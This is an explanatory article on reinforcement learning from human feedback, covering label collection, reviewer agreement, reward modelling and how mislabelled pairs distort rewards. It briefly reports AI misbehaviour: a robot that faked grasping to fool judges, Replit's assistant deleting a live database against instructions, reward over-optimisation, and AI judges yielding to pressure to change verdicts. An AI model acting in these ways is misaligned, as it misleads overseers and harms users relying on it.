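# Reinforcement learning from human feedback: how labelled good and bad outputs affect a model's reliability

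## What reinforcement learning from human feedback is and what reliability means

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training an AI model on people's judgements of its outputs. Reviewers compare two or more answers to the same request and mark which is better. Engineers then adjust the model to produce more answers like the ones reviewers preferred. The method grew out of work on simulated robots and video games, and became widely known through chatbots such as ChatGPT. Whether it makes a model more reliable depends on what reviewers notice and on what "reliable" means.

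### From predicting text to answering questions

A language model is a program that computes how likely each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is, given the text so far. To produce an answer, it picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. Developers first train the model on an enormous collection of writing, much of it from the web, adjusting it to give higher probability to what people wrote. This stage is called pretraining.

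What people write is often true, but predicting it is a different goal from telling the truth. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started from this difference when they developed InstructGPT, an early family of OpenAI models that follow instructions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, they explain that predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. On a web page, a question may be followed by a good answer, another question or a confident mistake.

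Cleaning the data would not remove the problem. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that pretraining produces errors even when every training example is true. Their argument turns the language model into a classifier: count a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability, and as an error otherwise. If this classifier often fails to separate true statements from false ones, the model must also generate false ones, at a rate of at least roughly twice the classifier's error rate. (The exact bound subtracts two terms, which are small when false answers far outnumber true ones and the model's probabilities fit the data well.)

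Birthdays are the clearest case, because nothing in a person's name predicts the date. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, the theory predicts that a freshly pretrained model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's own birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Fabrication is not inevitable for every system, since a program that looked up answers in a fixed list of facts and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never fabricate. But such a program would be poor at modelling human text, which is the aim of pretraining.

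The usual next stage is fine-tuning on demonstrations, in which the model trains further on good answers that people have written to sample prompts. InstructGPT's demonstrations covered about 13,000 prompts. This teaches the model to respond to a request instead of continuing it, but imitation is an imprecise way to teach accuracy. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that the training objective does not distinguish an invented fact from a different choice of synonym, since both depart from the demonstration. It also pushes the model to copy weak demonstrations along with good ones.

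### One prompt through the pipeline

RLHF adds judgements of the model's own answers. Suppose the prompt is "How do I tell whether a year is a leap year?" Engineers sample two answers from the model, which in RLHF is called the *policy*, meaning a probability distribution over answers to a prompt.

Answer A defines a leap year as a year divisible by 4, except that a century year must be divisible by 400. Answer B defines it as a year divisible by 4 that is not a century year, then adds three friendly, correct examples: 2024 was a leap year, 2023 was not, and 1900 was not. However, Answer B's rule is wrong for one year in every 400, such as 2000, which was a leap year.

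A reviewer with two minutes checks B's examples, finds them correct and likes the explanation, so the reviewer marks B as chosen and A as rejected. The two marked answers form a preference pair. B is now a false positive, a wrong output that a reviewer has accepted as right.

Next, engineers train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. They adjust it over many thousands of pairs until it tends to score chosen answers above rejected ones. The label on the leap-year pair does not include the reviewer's reason for preferring B. B differs from A in its worked examples, warm tone and shorter rule, and the reward model could learn to give higher scores for any of them.

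In the last step, the policy answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A KL penalty, which grows as the policy's answer probabilities move away from those of a frozen earlier copy (the reference model), discourages large changes. With enough pairs like this one, the policy will state B's rule more often than before.

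For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as reviewers and trainers. Their rankings of outputs for 33,000 prompts were used to train the reward model. The final stage used another 31,000 prompts with no human labels, so the reward model scored every output. If the reviewer had thought of the year 2000, the same process would have pushed the model towards A. The reward model starts out as a language model, so it may retain some information about leap years that reduces the effect of one bad label among many good ones. It has much less to counter a mistake that most reviewers share.

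### Where the method came from and where it stands

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to train systems on tasks where people can recognise good performance but cannot easily demonstrate it or define it with a formula. Their reviewers watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one, usually within three to five seconds. On simulated robotics tasks, training with 700 such comparisons produced results close to those from training on the true reward. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. Reviewers needed to see less than 1% of what the system did.

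The researchers allowed for carelessness by assuming a 10% chance that a reviewer answered at random. Random errors tend to cancel out over many comparisons, but the leap-year mistake, which careful reviewers also make, skews the comparisons in the same direction each time.

Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts, using about 65,000 comparisons. Reviewers preferred their smaller model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times larger that had learned only from demonstrations. Ouyang and colleagues extended the method to a wide range of instructions, and reviewers preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Both results come from models that are now historical and measure how often people liked an answer rather than whether it was correct.

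By 2023, RLHF had become the main way to fine-tune language models before release, according to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023). In 2026, developers use it alongside training on verifiable rewards, where an automatic check, such as a unit test or a comparison with a known answer, computes the reward. Automatic checks suit much of mathematics and programming, but people still have to judge tone, usefulness and advice that no program can mark. Even in mathematics and programming, a check can miss errors. A test of leap-year answers would catch the error in B only if it included 2000 or another year divisible by 400.

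### Four senses of reliability

In its plainest sense, reliability is accuracy, or how often answers are right. A model that applied B's rule to years picked at random would score 99.75% and still be wrong about how the calendar works. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue on broader grounds that average benchmark accuracy measures capability and cannot by itself establish reliability. They say a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a stated range of operating conditions and evidence gathered under those conditions.

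Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, about 80% should be correct. A model that gave every answer 80% confidence and was right 80% of the time would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would not help a user decide which answers to check. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) therefore also measure discrimination, which is whether successes get higher confidence than failures. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 as agents that carry out tasks with software tools. Calibration had improved noticeably in the recent models. Discrimination had not improved on GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks, and was worse in some of the newest models.

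A reliable model should also decline when it lacks the information to answer. Ordinary grading discourages this. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a guess can only help. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model a confidence threshold *t* and charging *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a mistake. With probability *p* of being right, the expected score for answering is then

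*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 0.9 a mistake costs nine points, so a model that is 70% sure does better to abstain. Reviewers can recreate the old incentive without meaning to, if they prefer a confident guess to an honest admission of ignorance. Pan and colleagues count abstaining, or passing the case to a person, as a success when the system detects that its reasoning lacks support. A model that always abstained would never be wrong, of course, so this sense needs accuracy beside it.

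The remaining sense of reliability is about rare, severe failures. Rabanser and colleagues calculate this risk as the probability that an agent breaks a rule multiplied by the average severity when it does. They keep the result out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the other 1% would still have a good average score. One of their examples is Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a live database despite instructions not to. In their simulated customer-service tests, the newest models broke far fewer rules than older ones, but wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

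These researchers deliberately exclude accuracy from their definition of reliability, which includes consistency across repeated runs and robustness to changes in wording or tools. By that definition, reliability improved only slightly over two years in which capability rose rapidly. The result rests on two benchmarks with one software set-up for each, so it is more a reason not to infer reliability from accuracy than a measurement of the whole field. It also does not separate the effect of RLHF from the effects of other changes between models.

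### Correctness, human approval and training reward

The leap-year example contains three separate verdicts on the same two answers.

| Verdict | What decides it | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | The best available standard, such as full tests or experts without a time limit | Right | Wrong |
| Human approval | A reviewer working under ordinary limits | Rejected | Chosen |
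| Training reward | The score that training raises, usually from a reward model | Lower | Higher |

Training acts on the bottom row. It improves correctness only as far as the training reward tracks approval and approval tracks correctness.

People can approve of behaviour that only looks successful. *Learning from human preferences* (2017), OpenAI's post about the work with Christiano, describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object. Instead, it moved its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it, which fooled the people judging it. The researchers dealt with the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help the reviewers judge depth.

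Casper and colleagues sort the failures of RLHF into problems with the feedback, the reward model and the policy. They call a problem tractable if better practice within RLHF could address it, and fundamental if overcoming it would take a method other than RLHF, though they admit the boundary is not sharp.

When reviewers give feedback, what they approve can differ from what is correct. Reviewers get tired, and pay per example encourages them to hurry. Casper and colleagues class such mistakes as tractable. They class problems as fundamental when people cannot judge a hard task well even with time and full information, or when an output misleads them. Comparisons also don't record how much better one answer is than another. Suppose one kind of answer is always worth 1 to a reviewer, while another is worth 10, but the reviewer recognizes its value only 40% of the time and otherwise rates it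 0. The reviewer will prefer the first kind in 60% of comparisons, even though their own ratings of the second average 4. This missing information also matters for severe failures, because an answer gets the same "rejected" label whether it contains a clumsy sentence or a dangerous drug dose.

The reward model can fail even when every label is right, because many different scoring rules fit the same set of pairs. Christiano and colleagues saw this in the video game Pong when they collected all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout. The system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played endless rallies. The comparisons came from a program with access to the true score, so reviewer error cannot explain the result. Casper and colleagues report a similar failure in language models, which often end up producing nonsense when trained without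 a KL penalty. This is over-optimisation, in which the training reward keeps rising while real quality falls.

The policy can also go wrong when the reward is perfect. Prompts in use differ from prompts in training, and the policy may have learned a habit that only happened to coincide with good answers, such as mentioning an exception to every rule. Reinforcement learning also tends to narrow the range of a model's answers, which may help or harm. If a model is 90% sure the answer is "yes", Casper and colleagues would prefer it to say "probably" every time than to say "yes" nine times in ten and "no" once.

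These faults are hard to find afterwards because developers usually judge a reward model indirectly, by training a policy against it and asking people to rate the policy's answers. The training and the test then both rely on human ratings, and Casper and colleagues warn that failures in the two will be correlated. Reviewers who overlooked the year 2000 while labelling will probably overlook it again when they grade the finished model, and its approval score will go up.

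## How reviewers' judgements are collected

A reviewer may have a detailed opinion of an answer, but only part of that opinion reaches the training data. How much depends on the form of the judgement, the written guidelines and the reviewer's working conditions.

### Forms of judgement

Suppose a different reviewer judges the answers to the leap-year question, remembers that 2000 was a leap year, and so sees that Answer A is right and Answer B is wrong. The model has also produced Answer C, which calls every year divisible by 4 a leap year. C is wrong for three years in every 400, compared with one for B. The table shows how B might do in each form of judgement. In the last row, the judge is the user who asked the question.

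| Form | What the judge sees | What enters the data | What goes missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise choice | A and B side by side | A chosen, B rejected | The reason, the size of the gap, and whether either answer is right |
| Ranking | A, B and C together | A over B, A over C, B over C | The same, so B's win over C looks just like A's win over B |
| Numerical rating | B and a scale from 1 to 7 | 4 | What cost B its marks, and whether another reviewer's 4 means the same |
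| Good/bad mark | B and a question, such as whether it contains a false statement | "Yes" | How serious the mistake is, and what B does well |
| Thumbs up or down | B, in the user's own chat | Thumbs up | Whether the user checked the rule, and what users who didn't click thought |

According to Lambert's online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, most developers train on relative judgements. Reviewers often record how strongly they prefer one answer to another, for example on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle. Anthropic's early RLHF work used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint, so reviewers had to favour one answer. But its researchers, like others, reduced each score to which answer the reviewer preferred before training the reward model.

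If the reviewer sees only B and C, B enters the data as the chosen answer even though it contains a mistake. Lambert points out that a model can still learn from such a pair, since B is less wrong than C. However, the label doesn't show that both answers were wrong.

Ranking produces many pairs from one reading of the prompt. Ouyang and colleagues asked reviewers to rank four to nine answers at a time. Ranking *K* answers gives *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs, so nine answers give 36. But if a reviewer misjudges one of the nine, the mistake can spoil all eight pairs containing that answer.

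Ratings can show that every answer to a prompt is poor, whereas a ranking shows only how the answers compare with each other. Engineers can turn ratings into preference pairs by matching the highest-rated answer with a lower-rated one. In the InstructGPT interface, reviewers rated each answer from 1 to 7, answered yes/no questions about it (including whether it contained a fabrication), and then ranked all the answers, with ties encouraged. The reward model learned only from the rankings, so marking an answer as containing a fabrication reduced its reward only if the reviewer also ranked it lower.

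Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings cost a company almost nothing to collect, and some training methods can use these single ratings without paired comparisons. But people who ask how leap years work probably don't know the rule, so they may not notice if an answer gets it wrong. A thumbs up for answer B shows that the user was satisfied, and B's friendly tone and correct examples could easily be enough to satisfy them.

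### What guidelines ask for

In its published InstructGPT instructions, now a historical example, OpenAI asked reviewers to look for answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless. Truthful meant accurate and not misleading, which included correcting a false premise in the question. For most tasks, reviewers had to put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness. They could still favour an answer that was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, as long as the subject was not high-stakes, such as medicine or law. Answer B might qualify, because a reviewer could find its examples much more helpful, its rule only slightly less truthful and the calendar a low-stakes subject.

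The published instructions to put truthfulness and harmlessness ahead of helpfulness covered the final evaluation of the finished InstructGPT models. When reviewers labelled the training data, they put helpfulness first. Ouyang and colleagues say that putting truthfulness and harmlessness first in training would have required difficult design decisions, such as when a model should refuse a request, which they left to later work.

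Developers rarely publish current guidelines, but one of OpenAI's leaked in September 2026. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), a report for the technology news site 404 Media, describes how reviewers read real ChatGPT conversations, summarise what they think the user wanted, then rate and critique several possible replies. According to the guide, an excellent reply shows an understanding of the user's intent, is helpful and accurate, and has a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Reviewers also watch for sycophancy and for claims to human experience. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* adds that they flag obvious mistakes but do not otherwise grade factual accuracy, and infers that other teams probably do grade it. B would probably pass under these rules, because its mistake is not obvious.

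Guidelines can ask reviewers to judge truthfulness separately from style. For *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark for AI models that judge other models' answers, reviewers chose the more truthful answer and the more natural one separately. They checked facts when needed and wrote a reason for each choice. In the leap-year case, this method could record A as more truthful and B as more natural. But *PRIMEAPE* used it only to build a test set, with 15 experienced reviewers and a second person checking the work. Using it for training data on the scale of RLHF would cost far more.

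Features that the written guidelines do not mention may also influence reviewers in unintended ways. Lambert warns that reviewers may give too much weight to the opening of an answer, or prefer longer answers and particular formatting.

### Who does the work

OpenAI hired the InstructGPT reviewers through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data company. It tested candidates partly on how often they agreed with its researchers about sensitive content and about which answers were better, with a flexible cut-off of 75% agreement. Of the 19 reviewers who answered a survey, three-quarters were under 35, and most came from the United States or Southeast Asia.

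Reviewers' pay and expertise vary widely. A journalist interviewed by Nieman Lab earned about $17 to $20 an hour on most projects for Outlier, an online platform for AI training work. She mostly worked in 30-minute blocks, rating real, anonymised chats against a rubric. A task might involve checking that a cover letter matched a job description, but the chats were often about literature, mathematics or health. A British worker in AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* started at $15 an hour but did about 12 hours of unpaid training alongside 36 hours of paid work, which averages about $11 an hour. A Project Lily reviewer reported earning more than $50 an hour, according to IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*, but described the work as repetitive and the guidelines as changeable and sometimes contradictory.

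Some reviewing requires specialist knowledge. Casilli, in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, reproduces a Guardian report on the thousands of people who rate Google's AI answers in fields including medicine, architecture and astrophysics. Specialists are scarce, and Lambert says developers must book reviewers for mathematics and programming weeks ahead. In his example of a smaller contract, worth about $500,000, the labels arrive in weekly batches over six weeks. Developers expect to discard more of the early batches while they and the supplier work out what the instructions should mean.

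OpenAI's Project Lily employs hundreds of reviewers to read ChatGPT conversations, some of which Cox saw. The reviewers don't see usernames, but they sometimes see a summary of the user's earlier chats, which can include where the person lives. OpenAI first filters out personal details but admits that the filter misses some. A few users had asked ChatGPT to keep the conversation to itself. Real conversations show what people ask, but the reviewer still has to guess what a stranger wanted, a problem Ouyang and colleagues also recognised.

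A week later, in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026), Cox reported that some OpenAI projects involve more than 10,000 contractors and that the rules forbid them to use AI. For contractors who check other reviewers' work, the ban includes Grammarly and machine translation. They may not use AI-detection software either, because OpenAI's project guide describes it as unreliable, so they look for signs such as repetitive wording and suspiciously fast work. Two of the three OpenAI contractors who spoke to Cox said people had lost their jobs for using AI, and one contractor who admitted using it shared an apparent dismissal letter. Mercor, a company that supplies reviewers, said it removes people once it confirms they have broken the rule.

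The ban on using chatbots protects the independent human judgement these companies are paying for. If a reviewer copies a chatbot's verdict, any mistake in it will be recorded as a human judgement.

A fourth worker, who had trained models for various AI companies, admitted to either choosing answers at random or deliberately choosing the worst one. Deliberately bad choices are worse because random ones tend to cancel out. The worker doubted that it mattered much, since hundreds of other people were also rating answers. Cox's evidence comes from internal documents and a few anonymous workers, and it does not show how common either practice is or that either has damaged any model.

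### How often reviewers agree

Developers can't check every label against a right answer, so they often measure how much reviewers agree. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues reported that InstructGPT's training reviewers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A separate group, who had not taken the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues had earlier found that their own researchers agreed 73% of the time when comparing summaries. In *TaP* (2025), agreement between people was nearly 80% on a sample of 300 answer pairs.

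These percentages look better than they are, because two people tossing coins would agree on half of all pairwise choices. A statistic called kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If chance agreement is 50%, InstructGPT's 72.6% agreement rate gives a kappa of about 0.45, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This figure is rough because reviewers could also declare ties. *SHARD* (2026), a study of safety training, reports a similar kappa of 0.48 for crowdworkers judging which of two answers was more helpful. At least two of the three reviewers agreed in 49 of 50 cases, but three people choosing at random among the three options, including a tie, would produce a majority 78% of the time.

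High agreement between reviewers can be misleading when mistakes are rare. In *PairPref* (2026), two people checked 200 pairs of test items. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199, so they agreed 99.5% of the time. Yet kappa was zero, because two people who accept nearly everything would agree that often by chance. They disagreed about the only pair that either of them rejected. When a model is usually right, high overall agreement may therefore be little evidence that reviewers can recognise its errors.

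Some disagreement comes from reviewers changing their minds. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared answers to judge how a chatbot should use its memories of a user. When they repeated some of the comparisons three days later, they preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 cases. Where they had originally called one answer only slightly better, they repeated the choice in 17 of 29 cases. There may be no correct answer to such questions, or to the open-ended requests in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), which collected 31,250 human judgements and found that their spread varied substantially between examples. On such tasks, a split vote may accurately reflect people's tastes.

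### Experts rating mental-health answers

Expert reviewers can still disagree. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 answers to invented mental-health prompts. The answers came in equal numbers from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2, and the psychiatrists did not know which model had written each one. After a 90-minute calibration session, they scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including correctness, empathy and potential harm, and were then interviewed.

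The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from the answers themselves:

variance between answers / (variance between answers + variance between reviewers + remaining variance).

Agreement below 0.40 is conventionally considered poor, and on the eight factors it ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. With all the scores pooled, only about 27% of the variation came from differences between answers. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised the figures, but the highest for any factor was still only 0.556. A second measure, Krippendorff's alpha, is zero when agreement is no better than chance. It fell below zero on four factors and was lowest, at −0.203, for how clearly an answer set out the limits of an AI's role.

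The interviews help explain that result. One psychiatrist gave high marks only if the answer explicitly reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional, and gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2. Another was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. In 163 of the 170 cases where the second psychiatrist gave a 4, the first gave a 2, so averaging their scores would give a 3, which matches neither psychiatrist's standard.

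One psychiatrist generally looked first for direct harm, another for whether the person would go on to seek help, and the third for cultural context and a clear statement of the AI's limits. Jafari and colleagues conclude that these clinical approaches are coherent but incompatible, and that more calibration would not reconcile them. They emphasise disagreement over suicide and self-harm, where the average deviation between scores was 0.598 and 0.566 points, compared with 0.461 for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder. But the deviation was slightly higher, at 0.602, for answers that might reinforce hallucinations.

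The study is only indirect evidence about RLHF, because it used ratings and RLHF mostly uses comparisons. If one reviewer always scores two points below another, the formula counts the gap as disagreement, but both would choose the same answer from any pair. Harshness doesn't explain all the disagreement, though. One psychiatrist's scores for empathy and for limits rose and fell almost together (a correlation of 0.90), while another's were only loosely related (0.40), so they were probably using the categories differently.

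The study also used only three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States. Each rated each answer once, so the study can't show how often a psychiatrist would have rated the same answer differently a second time. Jafari and colleagues present the study as proof that such disagreement between psychiatrists can occur, and call for replication with other panels.

### Agreement is not correctness

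Measurement researchers distinguish consistency, which is whether repeated judgements match, from validity, which is whether they measure the right thing. (They usually call consistency "reliability", which is different from a model's reliability.) Writing in the Hindustan Times, the software engineer Spurthi Tallam gives the example of a public-service chatbot that correctly explains who qualifies for a government scheme but leaves out the application deadline. If reviewers were instructed to check only whether the statements are true, they would all approve the answer. Their judgements would be consistent but not valid, because people relying on the answer could miss the deadline.

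Reviewers can also agree on a factual mistake. For example, five reviewers might all have learned at school that century years are never leap years. If they all choose the incorrect answer for this reason, every pair of reviewers agrees, so agreement is 100% even though the label is wrong.

A majority vote is more reliable than a single reviewer when each reviewer is more likely than not to be right and their mistakes are independent. If each of five reviewers has a 70% chance of choosing correctly, the majority will be right about 84% of the time. Voting is less reliable than asking one reviewer when the error is so subtle that most reviewers miss it. If each has only a 30% chance of noticing it, the majority of five will be right about 16% of the time.

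Now suppose a sixth reviewer joins, checks the year 2000 and chooses A. Only 10 of the 15 pairs of reviewers now agree, so agreement falls from 100% to 67%. The sixth reviewer is the only one who got the answer right, but a manager who judged the quality of the work by agreement would see a problem with that reviewer.

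## How judgements become a reward, and what mislabelled pairs do to it

Engineers usually turn reviewers' choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a method published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. Chess ratings use a similar idea, with the difference between two players' ratings predicting how often one will beat the other.

### From choices to scores

In RLHF the "players" are two answers, A and B, to the same prompt *x*. The reward model gives them rewards *r*(*x*, A) and *r*(*x*, B), and the predicted probability that a reviewer prefers A is

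P(A preferred to B) = σ(*r*(*x*, A) − *r*(*x*, B)), where σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*t*)).

The logistic function σ turns any difference in reward into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Because only the difference matters, adding 10 to every reward would not change any prediction, so a reward of 4 is not by itself evidence that an answer is correct.

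Engineers fit the rewards by reducing a loss, which is a measure of how badly the predictions match the reviewers' choices:

loss(*θ*) = −average of ln σ(*r*(*x*, *y*⁺; *θ*) − *r*(*x*, *y*⁻; *θ*)).

Here *y*⁺ is the chosen answer, *y*⁻ is the rejected one, and *θ* denotes the reward model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The average covers all pairs in the training data. For each pair, σ gives the probability the reward model assigned to the reviewer's choice, and ln is the natural logarithm, which is 0 for a probability of 1 and falls steeply as the probability nears 0. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, describe this as maximum likelihood estimation, which means finding the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable.

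If A's score is already 2.20 above B's, the predicted preference for A is 90%. Another label for A has a loss of 0.11 and a gradient of size 0.1 that widens the gap, while a label for B has a loss of 2.30 and a gradient of size 0.9 that narrows it. Each gradient's size is one minus the predicted probability of the label given. Nine labels for A therefore balance one for B, so if reviewers choose A nine times in ten, the gap stays at 2.20, which is ln 9. If a share *p* of the labels favours A, the gap settles at ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

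### Random mistakes and shared mistakes

A is the right answer to the leap-year question, and B is a wrong answer that sounds confident. The table gives the reward gap in three cases.

| What happens to the labels | Share favouring A | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers prefer the right answer 90% of the time | 90% | 2.20 in A's favour |
| The same, but a fault flips 20% of labels at random | 74% | 1.05 in A's favour |
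| Reviewers prefer the confident wrong answer 60% of the time | 40% | 0.41 in B's favour |

In the second case, A keeps 80% of its own labels and gains 20% of B's, so its share is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. The reward gap shrinks by about half but still favours A, as it would for any flip rate below 50%. An engineer who knew the flip rate could recover A's original share by calculating (0.74 − 0.2)/(1 − 2 × 0.2) = 0.9.

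In the third case, more labels make things worse, because the reviewers' mistakes are shared and don't average out as random ones would. With 100 labels, the share favouring B is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so A might come out ahead by luck. With 10,000 labels, the uncertainty is about one point, and the reward model will almost certainly prefer the wrong answer. An engineer couldn't detect the problem from the labels, since a 60% preference for B looks the same whether B is better or most reviewers missed its mistake.

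Many pairs receive only one label, so the averaging has to happen across similar pairs, such as other questions about the calendar.

Even a weak shared preference can matter. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) reports that the longer answer is preferred 56% to 63% of the time in open preference datasets. Some longer answers are better because they contain more of what the user needs. But reward models trained on such data come to link length strongly with reward, so long answers that are wrong also score higher.

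A single reward also doesn't show why a vote was split. The gap is 0.41 whether every reviewer leans slightly towards B or 60% firmly prefer B and 40% firmly prefer A. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces a reward model that produces a spread of possible rewards for each answer. In a comparison with repeated human judgements, the spread had more separate peaks where people disagreed more. An engineer could use this to find disputed answers and send them to an expert, though the peaks do not show which group is right.

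### Swapped choices that people did not notice

The arithmetic so far depends on reviewers having stable preferences to record. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) challenges this assumption with a method from psychology. In a well-known experiment, researchers asked people to choose between photographs of faces, secretly swapped the photographs and asked them to explain their choice. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and they confidently justified choices they had not made. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

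Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and asked each to choose the better answer in 20 pairs of chatbot answers. The pairs came from HH-RLHF, a public collection of about 160,000 preference pairs from Anthropic's early work on helpful and harmless assistants. After half the choices, participants had to write a justification on a new page that showed only the answer they had selected. Four times per participant, the page instead showed the answer they had rejected, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one."

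Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went unnoticed, and 39 of the 50 people never objected. One participant had chosen an answer explaining how the planet Venus came to be associated with Lucifer. The swapped answer claimed that Lucifer was a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

These results are weaker evidence against the original preferences than the 91% suggests. In a real labelling project, nobody swaps the answers, and the choice is recorded before any justification is given. Wu argues that someone who notices a swap and keeps quiet produces the same corrupted label as someone who misses it, but here the experimenter corrupted the label. Someone who misses a swap also would not necessarily choose the other answer next time.

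The justifications give some idea of what participants remembered. In 34.5% of the swaps, participants' reasons matched the answer they had originally chosen, so they had kept some of their original preference. In 21% the reasons matched the swapped answer, and in 35.5% they were too vague to match either ("Good response. I like it"). Language models did most of this sorting, so the exact percentages are less certain. Some participants also noticed the trick without objecting, since nine people who had never objected described it in a questionnaire afterwards.

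A more direct test would be to ask the same people to judge the same pairs again, as in the small study of chatbot memory, but Wu leaves this to future work. Participants' choices matched the existing HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time, when chance would give 50%, and this may be more relevant to RLHF than the experiment's more striking results. The low agreement could mean that the participants or the original labellers chose carelessly, or that the responses in some pairs were about equally good.

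### Fifteen AI judges

Developers who distrust human labels can ask a language model to judge instead. Wu tested fifteen models on 200 pairs of answers. Each model chose an answer and gave its reasons, and the next message thanked it for preferring the other one. Nine models accepted this false statement no more than 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33% of the time.

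The models could check their earlier reasons, which were still in the conversation. When their first reply contained only the choice, four models accepted significantly more false claims. DeepSeek-R1 accepted 51.7%, up from 1.5%. Six others still detected nearly all of them.

Open pressure was far more effective. In another version, the message correctly described the model's choice, then said the other answer was much better and the model should reconsider. The median model gave in 91.4% of the time. This figure covers thirteen models, because a coding error spoiled the test for the other two.

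The fifteen models included GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 but none of the strongest models of 2026. An AI judge that labels training data also normally answers once, with nobody arguing back. The pressure result is more worrying when the judge can see which verdict someone wants, such as when a user has stated an opinion in the conversation it is judging.

### Reward models trained on swapped labels

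The third experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* is the closest to the worked example. Wu swapped the chosen and rejected answers in 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the HH-RLHF pairs, then trained two kinds of reward model on the data, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion.

The smaller model's accuracy on unaltered test pairs fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped, and by 4.5 points with 30%. The average reward gap between chosen and rejected answers shrank much faster, halving at about 16% wrong labels for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. Wu presents this as a hidden danger, because a developer who checked only accuracy would notice little change. But the pattern also follows from the Bradley-Terry model. In the leap-year example, flipping 19% of labels at random would halve the gap, but A would still score higher, and accuracy depends only on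 which answer scores higher.

When half of the labels are swapped, they contain no information about quality. Wu had each reward model pick the best of up to 64 answers to a prompt, then scored the picks with a reward model trained on the original labels. The model trained on half-swapped labels did no better than random picking. The scores it gave its picks still rose with the number of answers, because the highest of 64 scores is usually higher than the highest of four under any scoring rule. A rising training reward is therefore poor evidence of improvement, even before over-optimisation begins. The model trained on half-swapped labels also tended to score longer answers higher, with a rank correlation of 0.39 between length and reward.

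The damage depends on which labels are wrong as well as how many. Wu also swapped the 30% of pairs with the widest reward gaps and, separately, the 30% with the narrowest. Swapping the wide-gap pairs reversed the smaller model's ranking of 23% of test pairs, while swapping the close calls reversed 40%. Random swapping reversed slightly more, 44%, but only when half of all labels were swapped. Wu argues that much of what a reward model learns comes from close calls. If so, subtle errors are a particular problem, because an answer with one hidden mistake will often look about as good as a correct one.

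These reward models are small, and Wu accepts that production models, which typically have 7 billion to 70 billion parameters or more, may tolerate more wrong labels. HH-RLHF also contained mistakes before any labels were swapped. But large labelling faults do occur in practice. Wu cites a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, that people found only by reading the data months after its release. Correcting the bug changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples.

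### Reward models that resist their own labels

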